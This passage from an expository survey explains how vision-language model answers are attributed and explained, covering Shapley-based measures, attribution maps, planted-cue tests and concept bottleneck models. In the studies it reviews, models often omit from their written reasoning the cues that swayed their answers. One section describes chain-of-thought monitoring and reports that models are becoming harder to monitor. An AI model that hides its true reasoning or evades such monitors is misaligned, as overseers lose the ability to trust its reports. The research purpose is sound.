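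where S runs over all sets of the other tokens. In other words, the tokens enter one by one in a random order, and φⱼ is the average change when token j enters. The values add up to the difference between the full output and the output with everything masked. Two tokens that always contribute equally get equal values, and a token that never changes anything gets zero.

An invented example with only two players, the photograph and the question, shows the calculation. Suppose that the probability of "red" is:

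- 0.2 with neither the photograph nor the question
- 0.3 with the photograph alone
- 0.6 with the question alone
- 0.9 with both

If the photograph enters before the question, it adds 0.1, and the question then adds 0.6. If the question enters before the photograph, it adds 0.4, and the photograph then adds 0.3. The averages are

φ(image) = ½(0.1 + 0.3) = 0.2

φ(text) = ½(0.6 + 0.4) = 0.5

and they add up to 0.7, which is 0.9 − 0.2. The text gets 71% of the credit, although the question contains no information about the colour of this particular bus. It tells the model to name a colour, and the model may already associate buses with red.

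A model with probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 has the same Shapley values as the original example, but in this model the photograph adds 0.2 whether or not the question is present. In the original example, the photograph adds three times as much with the question as without it. Shapley values split the joint effect equally between the two inputs, so they do not show how much the model combined them.

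Parcalabescu and Frank used Shapley values to measure how much VLMs rely on each kind of input. Their measure, MM-SHAP, computes a value for every word token and image patch, then adds up the absolute values for each kind:

Φ(text) = Σ |φⱼ| over the words

Φ(image) = Σ |φⱼ| over the patches

text share = Φ(text) / (Φ(text) + Φ(image))

MM-SHAP uses absolute values so that evidence for and against the output does not cancel out. If one patch has a value of +0.3, another has −0.1, and the words' values are all positive and add up to 0.5, the image's total is 0.4 and its share is 44%. With signed values, its share would be 29%. MM-SHAP thus measures how strongly an input affected the answer, in either direction. Because n tokens have 2ⁿ subsets, the method samples 2n + 1 of them and usually divides the image into only 16 patches.

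Earlier studies measured how much a model relied on the image by how much its accuracy fell without it. Parcalabescu and Frank point out that this method fails when the model has to judge whether a caption matches an image. A model that correctly rejects a caption about a cat for a photograph of a dog will also reject it when the photograph is blank. Its accuracy does not change, so the image appears unimportant, although the model may have used it. With MM-SHAP, they found that CLIP used image and text about equally, LXMERT relied more on the image, and versions of ALBEF relied more on the text. This contradicted a widespread assumption that VLMs all neglect the same kind of input. The six models they tested are much older and smaller than Gemma 3, and most of the experiments examined match scores, not written answers.

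### When the answer is a sentence

The probability of a written answer y to a question q about an image I is a product with one factor for each token:

P(y | I, q) = Πₜ P(yₜ | I, q, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Each word the model writes needs its own map, and a word may depend more on the earlier words than on the image. If the model has written "a red double-", the next piece will almost certainly be "decker", whatever the photograph shows. Many methods rescale each map to a maximum of 1, so the map for "decker" will have a bright region even if the image had almost no influence.

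Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, designed a method called EAGLE to deal with this. It divides the image into regions, typically 64, and looks for a set S that scores highly on

F(S) = Σₜ p(yₜ | only S visible) + Σₜ (1 − p(yₜ | S removed))

where t runs over the words to be explained. The formula rewards both sufficiency and necessity. EAGLE adds whichever region raises F the most, repeats this until it has ranked them all, and then restores the regions in that order while tracking the probability of each word. A word's influence score adds up how far its probability rises above its lowest point:

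Iₜ = Σᵣ (pₜ(r) − min pₜ)

Here pₜ(r) is the probability with the top r regions visible. If "decker" stays at 0.98 throughout, its score is zero and the word came from the language context. If "red" climbs from 0.2 to 0.9, its score is high. Comparing only the probabilities with the full image and with no image would be less reliable, because a probability can rise and then fall as regions appear.

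For object words in captions by a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, EAGLE scored 0.81 on insertion (higher is better) and 0.21 on deletion (lower is better). The best rival, the Token Activation Map (TAM), scored 0.58 and 0.32. TAM multiplies the final vector at each image token by the part of the output matrix that belongs to the word. The margins were smaller for whole answers to questions, at 0.78 against 0.75 on insertion and 0.70 against 0.72 on deletion. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the larger role of reasoning and language in such answers.

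EAGLE chooses regions by almost the same quantities that insertion and deletion measure, so some of its advantage on those metrics follows from its design. On a different measure, the highest point of its map fell inside the outline of the named object in 74% of cases, compared with 60% for the best competing method. But this measure is closer to plausibility than faithfulness, because a model can infer a bus from a bus stop, and a faithful map would then highlight the stop.

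This kind of search can also correct wrong answers. For cases where a VLM was wrong about whether an object was in the picture, Gu and colleagues searched for one small set of regions to use as a mask. A single mask corrected 94% of the errors in one model and 96% in another. These rates are high, but a search that tries many masks on a yes-or-no question may find one that flips the answer without finding what caused the error.

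Earlier words can also affect the map for a later one. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution*, noticed that the map for a word often resembles those for the words and punctuation before it. They treat this similarity as interference, estimate it from a weighted average of the earlier maps, and subtract it. Together with a step that averages maps over several versions of the image, this raised a common score for overlap with labelled objects from 39.1 to 44.5 on captions by Qwen2-VL-2B.

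Wahba and colleagues have evidence that some of the overlap is real. Their method, WISH, estimates how much a word's score would fall if a given attention head could not attend to the image, and builds the map only from the most influential heads. It used 71 of LLaVA-1.5's 1,024 heads to explain "sheep" in one caption. WISH beat TAM and another recent method in 40 of 48 comparisons on deletion and insertion. In the caption "A woman … leads a horse", the map for the "a" before "horse" already highlighted the horse. Researchers had assumed that articles have no visual evidence, and one earlier measure penalised maps that showed any. If the model has already located the horse when it writes "a", subtracting the article's map from the noun's could remove part of the true explanation.

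An image can also influence the answer through the words that the model wrote on the way to it. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, give the example of an officer's cap. Counting only direct influence, the cap came 164th among 176 image patches. It rose to 51st when they followed the strongest path through the model's intermediate words, such as "wearing" and "badge", and to 2nd when they added up all paths. If Ŵ contains the direct influence of each token on each later one and γ sets the weight of longer paths, the total over all paths is

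R = γŴ + γ²Ŵ² + γ³Ŵ³ + … = (I − γŴ)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. Yuan and colleagues also found that joint rankings of words and patches favoured text. When a model correctly counted two dogs, two earlier methods put no image patch among their ten most important tokens, but included punctuation marks and the letters of the answer options. Their own method rescales the scores so that the image's total share matches its two-player Shapley value, calculated as in the bus example but with log-probabilities. This put seven patches in the top ten.

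### AnswerMap

*AnswerMap* (2026), by researchers at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology and Edge Hill University, proposes a map built from the model's answers about strips of the image. The method cuts the photograph into K horizontal and K vertical strips, usually eight of each. It shows the model one strip at a time and asks whether the thing in question, such as "the red bus", is present in it. The answer is the probability of "yes" relative to "no", computed from the scores z of the two words:

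p = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

The value for the cell in row i and column j is the product of the two strips' probabilities:

Mᵢⱼ = pᵢ(row) · pⱼ(column)

Sixteen queries thus fill an 8 by 8 map. If the bus is in row 3 and column 5, only the cell where they cross gets a high score from both. If there are two buses in opposite corners of the photograph, the method also marks the two empty corners, because the scores identify which rows and columns contain a bus but not which row goes with which column. The paper calls the method black-box, though in Casper and colleagues' terms it is grey-box, since it needs output probabilities. The method also ran on a closed model, GPT-6-sol, through OpenAI's API.

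The paper tests maps in two ways. In the agreement test, the researchers asked the model for an object's coordinates and checked whether the map was high there. They measured this with AUC, the probability that the cell containing that point scores higher than a random cell, so 0.5 is chance. In the deletion test, they took questions the model had answered correctly, covered the eight highest-scoring cells with grey, and counted how often the answer changed. The main results are for Qwen3-VL-4B on questions about text in photographs (TextVQA) and about objects and their relations (GQA).

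| Method | Agreement (AUC) | Answers changed, TextVQA | Answers changed, GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap | 0.824 | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Occlusion | 0.649 | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| Relevancy propagation | 0.656 | 36.8% | 17.1% |
| TAM | 0.693 | 33.2% | 8.8% |
| Attention, best layer | 0.380 | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Attention, last layer | 0.464 | 18.3% | 4.2% |
| Attention rollout | 0.457 | 9.5% | 3.4% |
| Random map or region | 0.486 | 8.2% | 4.5% |
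| Random region that no method marked | – | 3.3% | 2.7% |

Splitting the image into three and then five strips in each direction, and multiplying the two maps, raised agreement to 0.853 with the same number of queries. With a blank image, agreement was exactly at chance.

The researchers tested their own method with tests they had chosen. Its lead over occlusion on deletion nearly disappears on the other three models, where the two methods differ by less than one percentage point. Its lead over attention and relevancy is much larger on the model where the paper compares them all. Attention scored below chance on agreement on that model, but this does not hold for every VLM, since its best layer reached 0.634 on Qwen3-VL-8B.

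Agreement between the map and the coordinates also doesn't show that the marked region caused the answer. Both come from asking the model where something is, so the test shows only that two ways of asking give similar replies. The model could locate the bus perfectly and still answer "red" because the street looks like London. Deletion tests causation more directly, but a changed answer may not mean the model needed the deleted region. In one of the paper's checks, the model gave the same correct answer to some questions with the whole image removed. Covering just the marked region changed its answer to 22% of these, compared with 2.4% for a random region. In those cases, the partly covered image apparently misled the model, though removing the whole image had not.

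The maps had some practical value. Giving the model an enlarged crop of the marked region corrected half of its 42 wrong answers on 500 questions, although a random crop corrected 38% of them. Overall accuracy rose from 91.6% to 92.4%.

Researchers give different reasons for attention's mixed results. Chen and colleagues object in general to methods that rely on internal signals, because a strong signal in an intermediate layer may have no causal effect on the output. They did not test plain attention maps, but TAM, which depends on activations, worked much better on Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5 than on LLaVA-1.5. Song and colleagues (2026) instead argue that attention's faithfulness varies with the input. According to *AnswerMap*'s summary of their work, attention is faithful for some inputs, but for many others no single attended region is necessary for the answer.

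The two explanations are compatible, and they need different checks. Covering the highlighted region doesn't change the answer if attention is on a sink, because the region was irrelevant, or if it is on one of two red buses, because the other bus is enough. Both maps therefore fail a test of necessity. A test of sufficiency, like the one in EAGLE, can distinguish them, since one bus alone still supports "red" and a sink does not.

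### Sanity checks and an impossibility theorem

Doubts about attribution maps are older than today's VLMs. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) reasoned that if a map reflects what a model has learned, destroying that learning should change the map. They replaced trained weights with random ones, either throughout the network or one layer at a time, and compared the maps. In a second test, they retrained the model on shuffled labels. According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), some popular methods, including guided backpropagation, produced maps that did not depend on the model's parameters or its training data, so such a map might trace the outline of the bus even for a network that has learned nothing.

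*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result of the check depends partly on the images. The experiments used pictures that each contained several objects, such as a digit and a shape, with one model trained to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original check, passed on these pictures. Its maps highlighted the object that determined each model's output and looked different from those of a random network. Failing the original check therefore does not prove that a method is useless, and passing it shows only that the map depends on the model in some way.

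Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a more general limit for methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline. It is linear if, for a model that adds up separate functions of each feature, it scores each feature as if that feature's function stood alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, have both properties. The theorem also assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood of the input in question, and that the class of possible models includes many piecewise linear functions, a condition that ordinary neural networks meet.

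Under the theorem's conditions, no rule based only on the scores can be guaranteed to do better than random guessing at predicting how the output would respond to changes in one feature near the input. This includes predicting whether the output would rise or fall, or whether it would change at all.

A hypothetical example with one feature shows why. Suppose the feature is the redness of the bus, which is 0 at the baseline and 1 in the photograph, and the model's score for "red" is 0 at the baseline and 0.7 in the photograph. Completeness requires the attribution to be 0.7. One model's score might rise steadily to 0.7, so slightly less redness would lower it. Another's might rise to 0.9 at a redness of 0.9 and then fall to 0.7, so slightly less redness would raise it. The attribution is the same for both. A positive attribution therefore does not mean that more of a feature would increase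 the output, and an attribution of zero does not mean that the feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a medical study that treated criteria for entry to a clinical trial as having no effect because their Shapley values were near zero.

The theorem concerns the worst case over all models in the class, so a method might still do well on the models people train. Bilodeau and colleagues also found average-case failures, in theory for a distribution of polynomial models and in experiments on eight datasets. The theorem does not cover Grad-CAM, attention maps or occlusion, which are not complete in general, but that is not evidence that they work. It also does not rule out using Shapley values to divide credit, as MM-SHAP does, as long as readers do not treat the shares as predictions of what would happen if the input changed.

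Attributions are still reliable for linear models, and a plain gradient correctly describes the effect of infinitesimal changes. For other questions, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and running the model many times. Someone who suspects that the red awning influenced the answer can repaint it in the image in twenty colours and record the probability of "red" each time. This requires no attribution map, though a map may help in choosing what to repaint.

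The same approach can be used to defend maps, because researchers can test whether a map is good enough for one narrow purpose. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) tested heatmaps that are supposed to show which part of a medical image a VLM relied on. It checked whether the maps overlapped marked abnormalities more than shifted or random boxes did, whether they matched outlines drawn by radiologists, and whether covering the highlighted patches, one at a time out of 256, affected the output. Every VLM failed at least one of these tests, while classifiers trained specifically on chest X-rays passed all three.

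## Explaining an answer in the model's own words

A heatmap can mark the bus, but it does not show whether the paint, the shape or an advertisement on the side led to the answer "red". An explanation in words can be that specific. Users can get one by asking the model for its reasons or by using a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

### Reasons written before and after the answer

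A rationale comes after the answer, while in a chain of thought the reasoning text comes first. For an image I, a question q, reasoning r and an answer y, the model's probabilities factor differently in the two cases:

rationale: P(y | I, q) · P(r | I, q, y)

chain of thought: P(r | I, q) · P(y | I, q, r)

The probability of the answer depends on r only in the second case, so only a chain of thought can help cause the answer.

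The reasoning may still contribute nothing to the answer. When the model writes its answer, it can draw directly on the image tokens and the question, as well as on the reasoning. It may have had enough information to answer "red" before it wrote the first word, or a learned association between buses and red may have produced both the reasoning and the answer. Researchers test for this mainly by adding a known influence to the input and checking whether the reasoning mentions it, or by altering the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes.

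### Planting a cue

A planted-cue test adds something to the input that points to one answer without being evidence for it. In the bus example, an investigator could write "I think the answer is blue" below the question, or draw a tick on the photograph beside a blue square. If the model answers "red" without the cue and "blue" with it, the cue changed the answer. An explanation that describes blue paint but doesn't mention the cue therefore omits a cause of the answer. The test works without knowledge of the rest of the model's computation because the investigator supplied this one cause. For the same reason, it can detect only the omission of that cause, and an explanation that mentions the cue may be wrong about everything else.

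Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) ran such tests on 12 VLMs in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. They preferred these tests because the alternatives require more assumptions. Editing the reasoning assumes that no hidden factor shapes both the reasoning and the answer, and comparing the reasoning with an attribution map assumes that the map is faithful.

Their main test used 100 questions about which of two outlined objects was closer to the camera. The text cues were a hint, an asterisk beside one option, and the order of the options. The visual cues were a hint written on the image, a thicker outline around one object, and the objects' left-right arrangement. Each question had one version where the cue favoured the correct answer and one where it favoured the wrong answer. The difference in accuracy between the two versions measured the cue's influence. When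 a model's answer followed the cue in both versions, GPT-4.1 classified the reasoning as relying on the cue, mentioning but dismissing it, or leaving it out.

Most of the models, including those that had learned to reason by imitating written examples, almost never reported relying on a cue, however strongly it affected them. Models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers, reported cues much more often. But even these mentioned visual cues less often than text cues, and they hardly ever mentioned the thickness of an outline or the left-right arrangement. Balasubramanian and colleagues suspect that models report the cues that seem reasonable to use, such as a hint rather than a thick outline, but they acknowledge that they have no theory to explain the difference.

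The models' explanations also mentioned some biases learned in training far more often than others. In Waterbirds, a set of pictures that often show birds against the wrong background, the explanations mentioned relying on the background in 41 to 94% of cases, depending on the model. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which most blond people are women, they mentioned using gender to judge hair colour in 0 to 1% of cases.

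This contrast probably exaggerates the difference in honesty, because the two cues did not affect the answers equally. Misleading backgrounds lowered accuracy on Waterbirds by 7 to 64 percentage points. On CelebA, accuracy fell by at most 10 points when hair colour went against the usual pattern, and one model did slightly better. Many of the CelebA answers may not have depended on gender at all, in which case their explanations did not need to mention it.

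Some explanations showed the cue's influence without mentioning it. In one case, the model wrote that a refrigerator looked smaller and more distant than a door, then concluded that the refrigerator was closer. Such reversals were more common when the cue pointed to the wrong answer, so they could serve as a warning sign. They were rarer with visual cues, which models also mention least.

### Mentioning a cue and following it

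In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that mentions a misleading cue is less likely to fall for it. They used four open-weight models, and one task was to name the colour of a polygon. The researchers first marked the image to suggest a wrong colour, then added a text hint suggesting the same one. For each model, they kept only the scenes where it had answered correctly without cues and gave a valid answer under both conditions.

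They counted a targeted error when the model chose the wrong option that the cue suggested. A silent failure was a targeted error whose explanation mentioned no cue. The two rates are related:

silent failures = targeted errors × (1 − share of those errors that mention a cue)

Silent failures can therefore become rarer either because the model follows cues less often or because it follows them just as often but mentions them more.

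The second of these happened with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On 50 polygon scenes, the image mark alone produced 44 targeted errors (88%) and 40 silent failures (80%). Adding the text hint raised targeted errors to 49 (98%) but cut silent failures to 6 (12%). Someone who tracked only silent failures would have thought the model had improved greatly, even though it gave five more wrong answers.

Of the 49 explanations for these errors, 35 mentioned only the text hint, 3 mentioned only the image mark, 5 mentioned both and 6 mentioned neither. So 41 left out the mark, although the mark alone had misled the model in most of the same scenes. The experiment cannot show whether the model failed to register the mark or registered it without reporting it. The two cues also pointed to the same answer, so the mark may have made no further difference once the hint was there.

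A model can mention a hint in its explanation and still agree with it, so asking it to disclose hints does not ensure that it resists them. When Rahimiakbar and colleagues told Qwen2.5-VL-7B to describe its visual evidence and acknowledge any cues, silent failures on 40 polygon scenes fell from 6 to 0, but targeted errors stayed at 39. On 65 photographs with recoloured objects, targeted errors rose from 83% to 95% with the same instruction. In a separate test on 49 scenes, the hint was labelled as coming from an earlier annotator and possibly wrong. This reduced silent failures from 39 with the image mark alone to 5, but targeted errors stayed at 43.

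The results varied by model and type of image. Each pair of numbers in the table shows the results for the image mark alone and for the mark with the text hint.

| Images | Model | Scenes | Targeted errors | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polygons | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50 | 44 → 49 | 40 → 6 |
| Polygons | Qwen3.5-9B | 48 | 8 → 24 | 2 → 0 |
| Polygons | InternVL3.5-8B | 33 | 31 → 33 | 4 → 0 |
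| Polygons | Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 15 → 16 | 7 → 11 |
| Recoloured photographs | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68 | 19 → 57 | 19 → 49 or 50 |
| Recoloured photographs | Qwen3.5-9B | 45 | 0 → 8 | 0 → 2 |
| Recoloured photographs | InternVL3.5-8B | 41 | 12 → 27 | 12 → 14 |
| Recoloured photographs | Gemma-3-4B | 26 | 8 → 24 | 7 → 23 |

With a text hint added, three of the four models made more errors on polygons but fewer silent ones. On photographs, all four made more errors and more silent ones. Adding a text hint therefore doesn't reliably make explanations more open, but it made every model in the table more likely to choose the wrong answer. Results from smaller runs on closed models were just as uneven. GPT-6 Luna followed misleading cues on 19 of 22 questions about artistic style and visual similarity and never mentioned them, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed them on 20 of 42 polygon scenes and mentioned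 them every time.

Rahimiakbar and colleagues present their main result as a counterexample, and the evidence supports this modest claim. They singled out the Qwen2.5 polygon comparison after seeing the results. The 95% interval for its 10-point rise in errors runs from 2 to 18 points, but it includes zero once they correct for all 24 comparisons in the study. The evidence for the 68-point fall in silent failures is much stronger. Adding text also made the cues stronger and easier to mention, so the comparison does not show that mentioning a cue causes errors. The open models had only 4 to 9 billion parameters, and the study did not test reasoning-enabled versions. A language model labelled the explanations, though it agreed with human reviewers on 112 of 113 judgements.

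### Altering the reasoning

Some VLMs can enlarge parts of an image while they reason, so their chain of thought alternates between text and cropped pictures. In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) altered the text and the crops separately in two such models, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner. They had GPT-4o insert mistakes into the text, and they replaced each crop with one from a different part of the image. They then compared each model's accuracy after each kind of change with its accuracy when the reasoning was unaltered.

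On V\* Bench, which asks about small objects in high-resolution images, corrupting the text lowered DeepEyes's accuracy by 13.1 percentage points, and corrupting the crops lowered it by 1.1. For Pixel-Reasoner the drops were 8.2 and 1.6 points. Neither drop from corrupted crops was statistically significant. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models make little use of the visual steps, and they blame the training, which rewarded the models for using the zoom tool whether or not the crop showed anything relevant. GPT-4o could answer the questions from the crops alone for 59% of DeepEyes's crops and 41% of Pixel-Reasoner's.

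The small effect of replacing the crops shows only that they added little beyond the text and the full image. The researchers kept the text fixed and left the original image available. If a model had enlarged the bus and written "the bus is red", it could still read the answer from that sentence after the crop was replaced. The crops may have helped the model write the text in the first place. The two alterations also differ in strength, because a false statement can point to a wrong answer, while an irrelevant crop only removes evidence.

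Liu and colleagues then trained a model with an extra reward for crops that were small and sufficient for another model to answer the question. Corrupting its crops lowered accuracy on V\* Bench by a significant 3.7 points. Corrupting its text lowered accuracy by 17.8 points, more than in either of the other models. The training may have made the crops more useful, but the text still influenced the answer far more.

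Even a large effect of altered text does not prove that the reasoning in it mattered. Rahimiakbar and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B 50 recoloured photographs with misleading cues and supplied different texts for it to continue from:

| Text supplied before the answer | Correct answers out of 50 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| The reasoning it wrote when misled | 3 |
| The reasoning it wrote without cues | 30 |
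| Only the answer it gave without cues | 38 |
| The reasoning it wrote without cues, with the answer removed | 1 |

Replacing bad reasoning with good reasoning raised the score from 3 to 30, but the model may have copied the conclusion rather than used the reasoning. The answer alone worked better, and the reasoning barely helped without it. However, what remained after the researchers removed the answer was mostly generic advice on how to approach the question, so more specific visual reasoning might have helped. Researchers who edit a chain of thought should check whether the edit also changes a stated answer.

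### Comparing explanations with the picture and with behaviour

Another way to test an explanation is to check whether its statements are true. Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a spot-the-difference test, *SPD-Faith Bench*, built from 3,000 pairs of photographs in which they had recoloured, moved or removed objects. On pairs with two to five differences, GLM-4.5V scored 92.5 out of 100 for detecting differences, but only 58.3% of the differences it described were real. Lv and colleagues call this "seeing but lying".

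The scores do not justify that phrase. The detection score measures only how close the model's count is to the true number. By the paper's formula, a model that always guessed three would score about 70 without looking at the pictures. The researchers then told each model that its own count was correct and asked it to find that many differences, which encourages a model that counted too many to invent some. A false description also shows only that the explanation is wrong about the image. The explanation could still be faithful to how the model reached its answer, for example if the model misjudged a colour and then reported that misjudgement.

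The benchmark is more informative about consistency. Lv and colleagues asked models in separate questions whether two pictures were the same and whether they were different. GPT-4o contradicted itself on 5% of the easy pairs and 23% of the hard ones. Qwen2.5-VL-7B contradicted itself less often on hard pairs (12%) than on easy ones (23%), because it usually missed the difference in the hard pairs and called the pictures the same.

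Models can also state a general rule that an investigator can compare with their later answers. In *When to Call an Apple Red*, Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) asked five VLMs and 173 people how much of an object must be a certain colour before they would call it that colour, then showed them partly coloured line drawings and asked what colour each object was. A respondent who sets the threshold at 50% should call an apple that is 40% red "white" and one that is 60% red "red". No threshold is correct in itself, so the test measures only whether answers follow the stated rule.

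GPT-5-mini broke its own rule in nearly 60% of cases for objects with a strongly associated colour. This figure is apparently for the amounts of colouring where it did worst. In one example it set a threshold of 50%, described the apple as mostly white, and answered "red". Four of the five models also named the usual colour for 15 to 25% of uncoloured drawings of such objects. The models' rules also changed between drawings. Qwen3.5-9B's stated threshold rose from 30% to over 60% as the drawings became more fully coloured.

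People also broke their rules. Those who stated a threshold before seeing the drawings gave an average of 60%, but they switched to the colour name at about 33%. Near the halfway mark, only around 30% of people's answers followed their stated rules. Nemitz and colleagues attribute this to a known tendency to overestimate how much of a picture is coloured, and report that people were over 80% consistent when judged by the thresholds they actually used. This standard is generous because the thresholds come from the behaviour they are supposed to predict. The researchers did not ask participants to estimate the coloured area, and the overestimates of 10 to 20% in earlier research are too small to explain the whole gap.

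The effect of familiar objects is the better evidence for a difference between people and models. People treated apples and abstract shapes alike. The models followed their rules 5 to 32 percentage points less often for objects in their usual colours than for shapes with a similar amount of colour. GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6 judged the coloured area accurately when asked, so poor estimation does not explain their results. The other three models tended to overestimate the area. The models' knowledge of apples affected their answers but was not part of their stated rules.

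### What written reasoning is good for

Written reasoning has practical advantages over the other kinds of explanation. People can read it without access to the weights or training in machine learning. It can also show a motive or a misunderstanding that a heatmap could not. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend searching it for signs that a system intends to misbehave, alongside other safety methods, but warn that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed. *Monitoring Monitorability* tested this approach on reasoning models and found that a monitor that reads the chain of thought outperforms one that sees only the model's actions, and that longer chains usually reveal more.

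The text is most likely to be informative when the model cannot do the task without it. Gemma-3-4B has 34 layers in its language model, which limits how many consecutive steps it can carry out before it produces a word. A result from the last layer can return to the first only as a written token. To count the passengers in twenty photographs of buses, the model may need to write down subtotals, and an error in one of these should carry through to the answer. It does not need such notes to name the colour of one bus. Most of the experiments above used questions about colour, distance or small details, so they provide little evidence about reasoning on problems that require many steps.

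Outsiders may not see a model's full reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of what AI companies offer their customers, found that OpenAI provides only summaries of its reasoning models' chains of thought, and that some Anthropic models omit the reasoning by default. A summary can leave things out, so a cue missing from it may still appear in the original.

Models are also becoming less dependent on writing out their reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better pretraining and some changes in architecture improve reasoning without a chain of thought. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that in AISI's tests, GPT-6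 Astra, without writing out steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes at most for earlier models.

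## Models built to be understood

Heatmaps and written reasons are attempts to explain a trained model without changing it. Rudin rejects this approach for decisions with serious consequences. Her argument is mainly about explanations that are themselves models, built to imitate a black box. If an imitation agreed with the black box on every input, people could use it instead of the black box. An imitation that agrees on 90% of inputs is wrong about the other 10%, and a user who cannot tell which inputs those are has little reason to trust any single explanation.

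Even an imitation that predicts a model's outputs well may use different information. COMPAS is a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to it, found that the fitted model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. Rudin answers that COMPAS may not depend on race except through age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. She also objects that heatmaps show which parts of an image a network uses, but not how it uses them. In one of her examples, the heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" are nearly the same on a photograph of a dog.

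Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. A list of three rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicts new arrests about as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. When she helped predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Readable results helped much more, because the team could find and correct errors in the data. But in both cases the input variables had obvious meanings. Rudin accepts that deep learning has large advantages in computer vision and that interpretability is harder to define there. For images, she claims only that developers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy.

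She proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would require organisations to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* describes a stricter version, in which the deployer must prove that no interpretable model is nearly as accurate.

All these rules depend on having a fixed task on which to compare two models. A hospital that uses a VLM only to detect fractures in X-rays has such a task, and could reasonably be asked to try an interpretable classifier first. Someone who wants to ask anything about a photograph has no such alternative, because no short list of concepts covers the colours, brands, jokes, positions and whatever else comes up in captions and conversations.

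Rudin's dilemma is also weaker for explanations that do not imitate the model. The statement "covering the bus changes this answer" can be true of Gemma without being a substitute for it. A perfect imitation helps only if it is simpler than the original, because an exact copy of Gemma would give the same output on every input without explaining anything.

### From image to concepts to answer

The best-known interpretable design for images is the concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. It has two parts:

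c = g(x)

y = f(c)

The function g, usually a deep network, turns the image x into a score for each named concept. The function f, usually a weighted sum, computes the answer from those scores alone. Developers train the model on images labelled with the concepts and the correct answer, and penalise errors in both.

In an invented example, a model uses three concepts to decide whether a photograph shows a bus or a fire engine. The photograph is of a red bus in front of a lamp post.

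| Concept | Score from g | Weight for "bus" | Weight for "fire engine" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red paint | 0.9 | 1 | 2 |
| Rows of passenger windows | 0.6 | 3 | −1 |
| Ladder on the roof | 0.8 | −2 | 3 |

The totals are

bus: 0.9 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 × 2 = 1.1

fire engine: 0.9 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6

so the model answers "fire engine". A person who reads the scores notices that the bus has no ladder and sets that score to 0. The totals become 2.7 for "bus" and 1.2 for "fire engine", and the answer changes to "bus". A heatmap might have marked the lamp post, but it would not have shown that the model had taken it for a ladder. The concept scores do not show why g made that mistake, because g is still an opaque network.

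The list of concepts limits how accurate the answer can be. These three concepts could not distinguish a bus from a red railway carriage, however clear the picture. Gao and colleagues say this loss of information is the main reason strict bottlenecks reduce accuracy. Besides the hybrids that let extra activations through, they describe concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a vector instead of a single number. The vector for "red paint" could then include information about the shade.

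Prototype networks use examples in place of named concepts. They make a prediction by finding training examples that resemble the input, so the explanation for "bus" might be a set of similar buses. People can look at these examples, but the model compares activations produced by an opaque network, so it may be unclear whether two photographs count as similar because of the vehicle, the weather or the camera.

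### Concepts from language models and CLIP

Labelling concepts by hand is slow. A standard collection of bird photographs has labels for 312 concepts on each of 11,788 images, or about 3.7 million judgements. In *Variational Information Pursuit with Large Language and Multimodal Models for Interpretable Predictions*, Chan, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2023) automated both the choice of concepts and the labelling. They asked the language model GPT-3 to list useful visual attributes for each class. For a blue jay, the list included several colours, a medium size, a long tail and a crested head. They turned these attributes into phrases such as "blue color" and "medium size", and CLIP scored how well each phrase matched each image.

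This let them work with up to 45,000 concepts and a million images. Their classifier, which is related to the concept bottleneck, treats the concepts as questions. It picks whichever is most informative given the answers so far, and stops when its prediction is confident enough. The classifier was more accurate with concepts from GPT-3 than with concepts annotated by people.

Accuracy can improve even when the concept scores are wrong. A photograph of a bird often gives no indication of the bird's size, so CLIP may give "medium size" a high score mainly because the picture looks like a blue jay. The score would then help identify blue jays without measuring size.

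### Concept leakage

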